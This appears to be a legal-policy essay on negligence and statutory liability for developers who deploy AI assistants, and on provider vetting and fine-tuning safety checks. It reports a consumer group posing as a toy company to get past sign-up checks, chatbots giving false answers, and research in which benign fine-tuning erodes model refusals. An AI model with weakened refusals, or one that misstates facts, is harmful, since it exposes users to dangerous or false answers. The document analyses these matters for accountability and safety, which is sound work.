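A company that takes reasonable care can still hurt people. If the boiler company buys the first round of testing and the assistant fails anyway, the injured customer may get nothing by suing for negligence. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate way to deal with harm from AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

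A careless company might still escape liability if a customer cannot prove causation. Out of 100 untested launches, 20 would fail, and testing would have prevented 15 of those failures. A customer hurt by an untested assistant could therefore argue that there is a 75% probability that testing would have prevented the injury, well above the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts generally require. Suppose instead that testing would have cut the chance of failure only from 20% to 12%. The company would still have a duty to test, because testing would save $40,000. But testing would have prevented only 8 of the 20 failures, or 40%, so on those statistics alone the customer would fail to prove causation.

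The customer's lawyers would look for better evidence, perhaps by asking the same model the same question a thousand times and counting the dangerous answers. They couldn't run this test once the provider had retired the model.

In practice, courts don't get a reliable figure such as 20%. Few American juries hear the formula, and judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. Testing is also the main way to find out how likely a failure is, so a developer that skipped it can hardly argue that the risk was too small to justify testing.

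### Industry custom and provider rules as evidence

Most companies decide how much to test by looking at what similar companies do. Courts also consider that practice, but they don't have to accept it as reasonable care. The classic authority for this rule is Hand's (1932) opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*.

In March 1928, two tugs left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three coal barges. A gale off New Jersey sank the last barge in each tow. The tugs could have sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater, which they passed on the evening the weather bureau broadcast a forecast of strong winds. Four other tows had already put in there, at least partly because of a milder forecast that morning. But the two tugs' only radio receivers were their masters' personal sets, which weren't working.

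The tugs' owner could point out that only one company in the business supplied receivers, while the others relied on their crews. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A good receiver cost little and gave a tug two forecasts a day. The court held the owner liable. One of the masters testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a similar forecast, which was good evidence of causation.

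In this case, some tugs carried radios and others didn't, so there was no settled custom to overrule. Hand reasoned that a court could therefore side with the companies that had thought the device necessary. These facts were less extreme than the case's fame as proof that a whole industry can be careless would suggest.

AI developers are in much the same situation, since Microsoft requires testing and a complaints channel while OpenAI mostly recommends them. A lawyer for the injured boiler customer could argue that Microsoft's requirements set the right standard and that a developer who did neither took too little care. The developer might answer that Microsoft wrote one rule for everything from poetry to tenant screening, so the rule doesn't show what this product needed.

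Custom can also help a defendant. In the barge case, Hand left open whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night and suggested that custom might settle the question. A developer that does what careful competitors do has a respectable defense, though a court can reject it.

A provider's written rule is useful evidence that somebody had recognized the risk and that a precaution was available. A developer who accepted terms requiring human review can't easily claim that nobody had thought of it. But the rule doesn't prove that the precaution was worth the burden. In many American states, breaking a safety statute can by itself establish a breach of duty, but breaking a private company's usage policy can't.

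The danger a rule is meant to prevent also matters. In the tugboat case, Hand set aside a federal statute on ships' radios because it dealt with transmitters for calling for help, and the tugs had needed receivers to hear the weather forecast. For the same reason, neither passing OpenAI's tests for hate and violence nor breaching its ban on political campaigning would be good evidence of how carefully the boiler company handled advice about gas.

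### Duties to the provider and duties to the public

The boiler company owes its provider whatever it promised in the contract. It also owes its customers reasonable care, whether or not it promised anything, and it can breach either duty without breaching the other.

If the company trains a competing model on OpenAI's outputs without permission, it breaks its contract. OpenAI can close its account, but boiler owners have no claim because nobody was hurt. If the company instead builds on Claude and never tests what the assistant says about gas leaks, a court could find it negligent toward an injured customer, even though it complied with every clause of Anthropic's usage policy.

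An injured customer generally can't sue for breach of the usage policy, because normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. There are exceptions for contracts meant to benefit someone else, but a usage policy is unlikely to qualify unless the provider intends it to. The customer can still use the policy as evidence in a negligence claim.

The contract doesn't bind the injured customer either, so the customer can still sue both companies. Clauses that make the developer cover such claims only determine which company ultimately pays.

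Contract duties can be stricter than the duty of care in negligence law. Careful testing is a defense to a negligence claim, but not to a breach of Anthropic's rule on agents. A provider can also act on suspicion, while an injured person has to prove their case.

Several parties may be at fault for one accident. In the barge case, the Second Circuit made the two companies responsible for loosening the ropes each pay the owner a third of the losses from the sinking. The owner bore the last third because its attendant was away. A court could similarly divide the cost of a gas explosion among the provider, the boiler company and a customer who ignored a warning on the screen, although many courts now divide losses by each party's share of the blame rather than equally.

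### Rulings on companies that deploy chatbots

Courts have so far had more to say about whether a company answers for its chatbot than about how much testing it owes.

The best-known ruling came in February 2024 from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission".

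The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which is negligence in making statements, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. That standard would not have been hard to meet here, since another page of the airline's website gave the correct policy. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, so the ruling doesn't cover how to divide responsibility with a company that supplied the model.

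A German case comes closer to that question. Aesthetify sells beauty treatments, and its website chatbot described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has such a qualification, and two of the three specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. A consumer association sued. Aesthetify replied that an outside firm had built and trained the chatbot using only accurate material from Aesthetify, and that the answers came from an autonomous system.

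On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify. The court regarded the chatbot as a technical tool that the company controlled. It relied partly on the fact that, after the complaint, Aesthetify had stopped the false claims by adding an instruction about specialist titles and a filter that blocked the word. This light customization fixed the problem and showed that the company could have fixed it earlier.

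The court ordered the company to stop making the claims. German unfair-competition law doesn't require fault for such an order, so the judges didn't have to decide how much testing would have been reasonable. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*.

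DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests, based on the two cases, that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable (without proof of carelessness) for statements by chatbots on their websites. That goes beyond the Canadian reasoning, which was still based on reasonable care. But if a tribunal infers carelessness from little more than a false answer, the difference may matter little to a developer. The law firm knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026. It advises companies to test, monitor and audit their chatbots.

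The pending American case closest to this subject concerns Snap, which built its My AI chatbot on OpenAI's technology and offered it to Snapchat users of all ages. In a complaint of June 2025, the Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) alleged that Snap had done so "without proper testing and safety protocols". Snap sued in federal court over Utah's use of its consumer-protection laws, but a judge dismissed that suit in March 2026 and left the state's case to continue (Bloomberg Government, *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement*, 2026). The dismissal did not address whether Snap had tested My AI properly. A judgment on that allegation would help developers much more than another ruling on false advertising.

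Another American case is relevant to companies further up the supply chain. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead against both companies, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). The companies had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but the judge said they had failed to explain why. In July she refused to let them appeal early, according to a George Mason University presentation (2026). The May ruling decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

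California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars the argument that Air Canada and Aesthetify tried. According to DLA Piper, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may no longer argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. The word "modified" plainly covers a developer who fine-tunes a model, but the law does not specify how much care that developer owes.

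### Statutes that define care or replace it

Legislators have taken different approaches to people who adapt or deploy models.

| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | Who is covered | Does care protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Applies to model providers since August 2025 | Modifiers who significantly change a model | Compliance does not decide compensation claims |
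| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Makers of software, and those who substantially modify it | No, if the product is defective |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Companies that build or deploy tools for consequential decisions | The law has no general duty of reasonable care |
| Texas HB 149 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Companies that develop or deploy AI in Texas | Yes, against state penalties |

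#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies such a model takes on those duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The usual indicator is training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. A modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

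Developers often don't know that figure because providers rarely publish it. If they can't estimate it either, the fallback is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields, another law firm.

Few developers will come near either threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the boiler company trains an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of repair conversations, it uses about 4.8 × 10^17 operations. The lower fallback threshold is nearly 70,000 times as high. Even a developer that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own changes.

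This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor guide to danger. A few hundred badly chosen training examples could teach the assistant to recommend relighting burners. The Act has separate rules for finished systems based on their use, so a company that sells a hiring tool can have duties under it without having trained a model.

#### The revised Product Liability Directive

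The Product Liability Directive could matter much more to the boiler company. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and the revised version expressly includes software and AI. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the revision into national law. Products placed on the market by then stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification afterward may bring them under the new ones.

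The directive treats AI developers as manufacturers, and it also covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. A software update or an AI system's continuous learning could count as a substantial modification, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025). If the boiler company launched its assistant in October 2026 and retrained it in January 2027, the retrained version might fall under the new rules. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system instruction presumably wouldn't count, but courts will have to decide which changes are substantial.

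Under this regime, a company can't defend a defective product by proving that it tested carefully. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the company also can't exclude this liability in its terms. It can be liable for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the householder whose kitchen burned down could claim under it, but a passenger who overpaid for a ticket could not.

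Strict liability does not necessarily call for more testing than negligence does. If the boiler company has to pay for every serious failure, it can expect to pay $100,000 without testing and $25,000 after the first round. The first round is still worth $30,000, and the second still isn't. But the company bears the remaining $25,000 of expected harm under strict liability, whereas the injured customers bear it under negligence.

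#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care and to carry out annual impact assessments. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, before the original was due to take effect on June 30.

The new law drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and recordkeeping for companies whose tools materially influence consequential decisions about people. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado's duty of reasonable care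 never took effect, so summaries of American AI law that still describe it are out of date.

#### Texas

Texas offers developers the most explicit protection. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans several deliberate uses of AI, such as developing systems intended to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. It presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. This presumption is slightly odd because the law's main bans depend on intent, not carelessness.

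The Act also gives companies a defense if they discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially comply with a recognized risk framework, such as the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. Lawyers sometimes call such provisions safe harbors, meaning that specified conduct guarantees protection from liability, but in Texas adopting the NIST profile isn't enough on its own.

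A company can use the defense without following any framework if it finds a violation through testing, including red-teaming, or learns of it from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred. Companies thus benefit from looking for problems and listening to complaints. Read literally, the defense doesn't require them to fix what they find. A separate provision encourages repairs by barring the attorney general from suing a company that cures the violation within 60 days of a notice and documents how it did so.

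Penalties for violations that a company can't cure run from $80,000 to $200,000 each. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules in court, although state agencies can add sanctions against people they license. Injured people can't sue under the Act, and its framework defense applies only to actions brought by the state. A boiler customer in Texas would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, where compliance with the NIST profile would probably be good but not conclusive evidence of care.

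### Should following a provider's rules protect a developer?

A legislature could go further than Texas and protect any developer that complied with its provider's terms. Without that protection, a developer might lose a negligence case even though it had done everything the provider asked. A jury that has just heard about an explosion may find the missing test obvious, although the developer had hundreds of possible tests to consider. Large companies can pay lawyers to estimate that risk, while a small one may not launch a useful product because of it. The provider also knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and it can update its rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Protection would give developers another reason to follow those rules.

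However, providers write their terms to protect themselves as well as the public, and an injured customer has no say in them. Because terms differ between providers, a safe harbor could excuse a developer using one provider for an omission that would leave it liable under another's terms. It would also contradict the main lesson of the tugboat case, that an industry shouldn't have final authority over its own standard of care.

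The value of a safe harbor depends on whether the provider has required the right precautions. Suppose the boiler company's provider doesn't mention testing for repair advice in its terms. Under a safe harbor that gave complete protection, the company could save $30,000 by skipping the first round of testing and leave its customers with another $75,000 of expected harm. If the terms did require that testing, the safe harbor would do no damage in this case and might encourage the company to comply.

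Supporters could reply that providers would improve their rules, because injured people who couldn't sue the developer would sue the provider instead. That is plausible if the provider expects to pay damages. But providers also compete for developers, and lenient terms that came with immunity would attract them. If a legislature protected providers from lawsuits too, they would lose this incentive to make developers more careful.

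Safe harbors based on current terms would also give developers less certainty than they might expect, because a court would still have to interpret vague words such as "thoroughly". The alternative is to let the provider certify compliance, but the provider would then be judging a customer that pays it.

In the post *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for a duty of care for chatbot companies and prefers duties written into law to voluntary commitments. A statute could still take provider rules into account by treating compliance with them as evidence of reasonable care, as negligence law already does, or by creating a presumption of care that an injured person could rebut.

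A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care seems the better compromise, if it applies only when the provider's rule addressed the danger that caused the injury and the developer can show that it did the required work. It would help a company that properly ran the gas leak tests its provider required, but not one that blocked hate speech and never tested what its assistant would say about a smell of gas. If required procedures have a weak record of making products safer, that would be a reason to make the presumption easy to rebut.

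## What do providers check before they grant access?

A provider could ask the boiler company for proof of its gas leak tests before letting the assistant launch. OpenAI used to review every product developers wanted to release on its API, though it never asked for that much. It ended this general review in 2022 and has since brought back advance checks for a few sensitive uses. Most other developers have to do little more than sign up.

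### The end of OpenAI's app review

In the early days of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, developers needed the company's approval before their apps could go live. According to a Packt programming handbook, this review helped prevent deliberate or accidental misuse and helped OpenAI and the developer plan for enough computing capacity at launch.

The changelog at the foot of OpenAI's usage policies goes back to February 2021. The first entry covers only generators of tweets and Instagram posts, which OpenAI did not permit. In March 2021 the company added detailed case-by-case requirements, and by November its guidelines listed uses it almost always approved. It reorganized the document around "App Review" in March 2022, then sorted apps into categories in June, with requirements for each.

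OpenAI dismantled this system within about two weeks that autumn. On October 25, 2022, as part of its move to an "outcomes-based approach", it told developers that they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an app. They could launch as soon as they had sent in a registration form, if they followed the policies and attached an ID for each end user to their requests. On the form, OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of the app's main features, under two minutes long. A developer in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* called the new process "a sort of self-assessment".

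OpenAI can't have learned much about safety from the form. The boiler company would have filmed its assistant recognizing a fault code and booking an engineer, but would have had no reason to film it answering a question about a smell of gas.

On November 9, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. It expected this to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a statement quoted in another thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

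The press did not cover the end of pre-launch review as news until the following March. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson explained that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" and that its monitoring had improved a lot in a year. TechCrunch noted that automation would also reduce review staff's workload and let OpenAI admit more developers while it was under pressure to turn a profit.

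Review can do some good even when nearly every app is approved, because some developers fixed their apps first, knowing they would be reviewed. Packt's handbook, for example, devotes part of a chapter to changing its sample app to fit OpenAI's guidelines before submitting it.

The argument from monitoring is better. Reviewers used to approve what the spokesperson called an "app idea in concept", from which they could learn little about what the product would tell its users. Monitoring lets the provider examine real requests and replies, but a customer may already have acted on a reply by then.

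OpenAI still has submission rules only for apps published inside ChatGPT. Under its terms for those apps, developers must follow separate Submission Guidelines and let OpenAI's staff use the app. A company that puts its assistant in its own phone app instead has nothing to submit.

### Advance checks that have returned

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models. The check connects an account to a real person but doesn't include a review of the developer's product.

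For the riskiest cybersecurity work, OpenAI also reviews applicants through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber before relaxing some restrictions. The provider has to find out who is asking and whether they have permission, because a security consultant probing a client's network and a criminal attacking it may send the model identical requests.

The program has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, Blue approval covers only the authorized person or service, and only for a specified workspace or API project, model and OpenAI product. Red requires separate approval. OpenAI warns that neither verifying an identity nor having Blue access is enough to unlock its specialist models. OpenAI rates the most powerful of these, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical" for cybersecurity, and customers must list the network addresses they will use before sending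 it requests.

Biology has a similar program for eligible researchers at approved organizations. OpenAI says approval is not automatic in either field. Companies that use the cybersecurity program in a managed workspace can't extend their access to customers or other third parties. For example, a consultancy could get approval for its own staff but not offer the same capabilities to its clients.

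OpenAI still reviews national security, law enforcement and intelligence work case by case, and this work needs its approval in advance. OpenAI may also let specific partners do things its policies otherwise prohibit. It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the partner's safeguards and its promises about compliance. The exception covers only the approved use. This resembles the 2021 system but applies to far fewer customers.

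The newest check took effect on November 20, 2026. Any "model-access intermediary" that lets third parties use OpenAI models directly must now get OpenAI's review and approval first (OpenAI, *November 2026 Usage Policies update*, 2026).

OpenRouter sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through a single account. According to its *Developer Platform*, customers need no card to start, and most teams make their first successful request in under five minutes. Developers could use a service like this to avoid the questions OpenAI asks its direct customers, unless the service asks them too. A provider might therefore want intermediaries to vet their own customers. Reviewing a few hundred intermediaries is also much cheaper than reviewing all their customers.

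The rule doesn't apply to a company merely because its app's features use OpenAI models, so the boiler company is exempt. A business that sold heating firms a kit for building their own assistants would be harder to classify. If the kit offered only boiler repair, it would look like an app, but if the firms could send the model anything they liked, it would look like an intermediary. In the 2022 forum thread about registration, developers asked the related question of whether OpenAI allowed apps in which users supply their own API key, and one doubted that anybody had ever had a definitive answer.

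Under its earlier code of conduct, as it stood in November 2024, Microsoft offered OpenAI models on Azure only to enterprise customers and partners that had registered and won approval. They could use the models only for the purposes they had declared. If the boiler company had registered a repair assistant and later used the model to decide which customers could pay in installments, it would have broken the code even if the credit tool worked perfectly.

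That condition gives a declaration some force after sign-up, which OpenAI's two-sentence form lacked. But it also prevented students and hobbyists from becoming customers.

### How a fake toy company signed up with five providers

R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, tested what ordinary developers have to disclose. They posed as a toy company and applied for developer accounts with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. They published the results on March 2, 2026, in *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*.

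Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that the first four providers asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the applicants intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

According to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the researchers called their company "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", which made their purpose fairly obvious. Google bans services for under-18s, so it might have been expected to ask a follow-up question. A program that searched new account names for words like "toy" would cost almost nothing, though it would miss toymakers without such words in their names.

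After getting access, the researchers used three of the platforms to build chatbots that simulated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

The test is good evidence about sign-up checks but weaker evidence about the providers' other defenses, because nobody sold the bears to children and monitoring had little chance to catch them. Its significance also depends on each provider's rules. OpenAI allows products for children, so a toy company that opens an account there has not yet broken any rules, while Google's terms prohibit the product itself. PIRG also found at least five toys online whose makers said they ran on Gemini. This suggests that the problem goes beyond a staged test, although the makers' claims may be false.

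OpenAI replied that it has strict policies to protect minors, that these apply to every developer on its API, and that it acts against those who break them. It added that it runs classifiers, programs that automatically label harmful text. PIRG had complained about what happens before a developer gets access, but OpenAI's reply covered only what happens afterward.

Cross sees a contradiction in letting anyone with a credit card build a children's product on a chatbot whose maker has not released a version safe for children. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar under-13s from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars under-18s. In a May email to supporters, PIRG president Park (2026) objected to AI companies handing child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about".

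A developer can make a model safer for children than the provider's own chatbot, so the contradiction is less plain than Cross suggests. For example, a toy could limit the model to 200 stories and replies that a teacher had approved. But another toy might use the same model with only a system instruction to be cheerful, and the provider can't tell the two apart at sign-up without asking.

Anthropic's question also lets it direct relevant customers, such as a developer who says it is making a toy, to extra rules before their products go on sale. Anthropic says organizations whose products let minors interact directly with its models should add technical safeguards, which may include age verification, content filters and ways to monitor and report problems.

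### Is advance vetting worth the cost?

OpenAI's experience in 2022 suggests that reviewing every app is expensive and mostly ends in approval. The cost depends heavily on whom the provider reviews. Suppose 10,000 developers apply, and 100 of them would release a dangerous product. Suppose also that each reviewer costs $60 an hour, spends 15 minutes on each application, and spots 60% of the dangerous products they review.

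The provider could instead ask every applicant whether their product is for children or could cause physical harm, and review only those who answer yes. Suppose 500 answer yes, including 40 of the 100 dangerous ones.

| Approach | Applications reviewed | Cost | Dangerous products caught | Cost per product caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everyone | 10,000 | $150,000 | 60 | $2,500 |
| Ask first, then review the yes answers | 500 | $7,500 | 24 | About $310 |

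Reviewing the other 9,500 applications would catch 36 more dangerous products at a cost of about $4,000 each. Under the Hand formula, this is worth doing only if the average dangerous product would cause more than $4,000 in harm. A gas explosion could easily exceed that, but the figure leaves out the delay to thousands of harmless developers, and the assumed 60% catch rate is generous for a reviewer who has only a short description. The targeted review would be worth its cost even under much more pessimistic assumptions. If reviewers caught only one dangerous product in ten, it would still cost less than $2,000 per product caught.

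Competition discourages providers from vetting developers before granting access. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told TechCrunch in 2023 that one of the company's biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers", and a developer who has to wait a week for one provider can start with another the same afternoon. This is a strong argument against making developers wait, but a weak one against asking them questions, since Anthropic competes for the same customers and its questions take about a minute to answer.

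False answers are a more serious problem. A toymaker that expects objections can describe its product as a general storytelling app, and a provider that doesn't check will believe it. The developers most likely to answer honestly may also be the most likely to test their products.

The answers are still useful. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they plan to make a product for children. A provider with that list can sample those customers' traffic more often and warn them about new laws, such as California's four-year moratorium on making and selling certain AI companion toys for under-16s, which starts on January 1, 2027. New York's five-year version, for toys meant for children 12 and younger, follows on February 22. If a developer lies on the form, the provider can later close the account for that reason, without having to argue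 about whether the developer's testing was "appropriate".

Retailers are now trying stricter vetting. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Amazon has removed several AI toys from its store and says brands must get its approval before selling them there. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, an advocacy group that had asked for the removals, welcomed the move but said a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". A retailer can examine the finished toy, but an API provider can't when a developer signs up, so providers should expect to miss more than retailers do.

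Vetting also requires developers to give up some privacy. Identity checks often involve sending a passport or driver's license to an outside verification company, and a breach there could expose the developer to identity theft. Many other companies already hold the same details, which partly answers the objection, but a leak could still harm the developer. Providers also ask what the developer is building, and a start-up may not want to describe an unreleased product to a company that sells its own apps and could copy it.

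#### Whether asking makes the provider more liable

A cautious lawyer might advise a provider not to ask developers how they will use its model, because a provider that collected the answer and ignored it would look worse than one that never knew. If a boiler company writes on a form that its assistant will advise people about gas appliances, the provider can't later claim it didn't know. After an explosion, an injured customer's lawyers would ask for the form and for a record of what the provider did with it.

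Children's privacy raises the same problem. The main US law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, bases some duties on whether a company actually knows that it is collecting data from children. It is debatable how far this applies to a company that only supplies the model, and that uncertainty gives a lawyer reason to be nervous about asking developers whether they collect children's data.

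But ignorance is an unreliable defense to negligence, because courts also consider what a reasonable company would have found out. Anthropic's sign-up form is evidence that asking is practical and takes little effort. As in the tugboat case, a court could side with the companies that take the precaution, which in this case are the providers that ask about children. News coverage of AI toys since 2025 has also made it hard for any large provider to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this use.

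The legal risk is therefore a reason for providers to ask only questions whose answers they are prepared to act on. A short form for everyone, with human review of products that are for children or could injure someone, seems a better policy than OpenAI's old queue or the sign-up pages PIRG found. It would miss developers who lie and some who are careless, and the provider would still have to monitor the products it allowed.

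### What an identity check says about care

An identity check establishes who is behind an account, so the provider knows whom to hold to the contract and a banned developer can't as easily return under another name. Making it harder to return matters in cases such as that of FoloToy, a toymaker that OpenAI suspended in November 2025, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). When PIRG looked again, FoloToy was still advertising access to a newer OpenAI model, though OpenAI said the suspension remained in place.

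Even a thorough check covers only the account holder. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with another toymaker, Alilo, and had seen no API activity from its domain (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). A toymaker in that position might be using a contractor's account or an intermediary, or might not be using an OpenAI model at all. OpenAI could not learn which of these was true, or that a toy was involved, by verifying the contractor's director.

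Providers also learn very little from identity checks about how carefully a developer works. These checks are informative in cybersecurity because the main danger there is a skilled person with bad intentions. The boiler company has good intentions, a registered office and a director with a valid passport. It would pass every identity check described here and could truthfully answer every question about its plans, even if it had never tested how its assistant responds to a report of a gas smell.

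OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its instructions for Trusted Access, where it tells approved customers that approval does not set up their tools or define the scope of their work. It says customers whose software can take sensitive actions should check each one against the approved scope before it runs, pause for a human when the risk is high or the case is unclear, keep audit logs, and block the action if the review system is down. A provider that wanted evidence that a developer takes care before granting access would have to ask for proof of precautions like these, such as a log from a trial run in which the software refused an unauthorized action.

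## How do providers test fine-tuned models, and what does a pass prove?

Microsoft and OpenAI test each model that a developer fine-tunes on their services and refuse to deploy it if too many of its answers are harmful. These tests show how the model behaves, which identity checks don't. A pass rules out very bad models, but a model that passes may still give a fair number of harmful answers, and the tests cover only the harms the provider looked for.

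### From training file to finished model

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on Azure fine-tuning jobs for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Before training starts, an automatic screen searches the developer's examples for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If any of this content is above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the developer which categories caused the failure. The boiler company might fail this screen if its old chat logs include a customer threatening an engineer.

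If the data passes, Microsoft trains the model and then simulates conversations with it, looking for harmful replies in the same four categories. Microsoft measures this kind of risk as a defect rate:

defect rate = replies above the severity threshold ÷ all replies tested

If 6 of 300 replies are above the threshold, the defect rate is 2%. Microsoft won't deploy a model whose rate is higher than it accepts, and it tells the customer which categories failed. Customers can't change the limits, even if they set up their own content filters for the live product. They don't pay for a job that fails either check.

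Microsoft runs these tests in a private workspace for each customer and doesn't store the training data for the tests. It keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. This protects the customer's data, but a developer whose model passed can't tell how narrowly it passed.

OpenAI also screens training files. According to an error message that a developer quoted in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, OpenAI may reject a file because too many examples violate its usage policies or because the file would train the model to produce outputs that violate them.

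OpenAI also checks every finished fine-tuned model, according to its *Safety checks*. Its 13 categories divide harm more finely than Microsoft's four. For example, hate with threats is separate from hate without them, and other categories cover propaganda, sensitive data and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold, which matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. If OpenAI ran equal numbers of tests in each category, a model that failed 30% in one and none in the other 12 would have an average failure rate of 2.3%.

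When a model fails, OpenAI tells the developer which categories it failed, so that the developer can change the training examples and try again. The job's event log has more detail on each category. But neither company's instructions give the number of test questions or the number of bad answers allowed.

### Amazon, Google and hosts of open-weight models

Amazon describes its checks more vaguely. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that appears when automated tests flag a job for material "potentially inconsistent" with Anthropic's license terms. AWS tells the developer to compare the training data with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the problem persists. The sample message doesn't identify a category or a line. The check concerns Anthropic's terms, so it presumably doesn't apply to the Llama and Nova models that make up most of Amazon's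 list of models that can be fine-tuned.

Google leaves the evaluation of a tuned model to the developer. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, evaluation after training is optional and the developer chooses what to measure. Google's sample code measures fluency. Google Cloud also provides metrics from the training run and charges for the optional evaluation. These tools can show whether tuning worked, but a model could get a perfect fluency score while giving dangerous advice, such as how to relight a burner in a room full of gas. Google may run safety checks that it doesn't describe in these guides, but the guides give developers no reason to rely on them.

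A company that hosts open-weight models could test its customers' fine-tuned models as Microsoft does. But blocking one that failed would achieve less, because the base model's parameters are public and the developer could repeat the training on rented machines. The makers of open models could instead require safety checks in their licenses, as researchers suggested in 2023, but they would have trouble finding out who had complied.

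### Why harmless training data can weaken safeguards

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even if the new examples have nothing to do with danger. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that screening the training data for toxic text won't catch this problem, because the data contains nothing toxic. This is the best reason to test the finished model as well as the data.

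Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how fine-tuning affected the safety of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5.

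The researchers trained the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, going through each collection once.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
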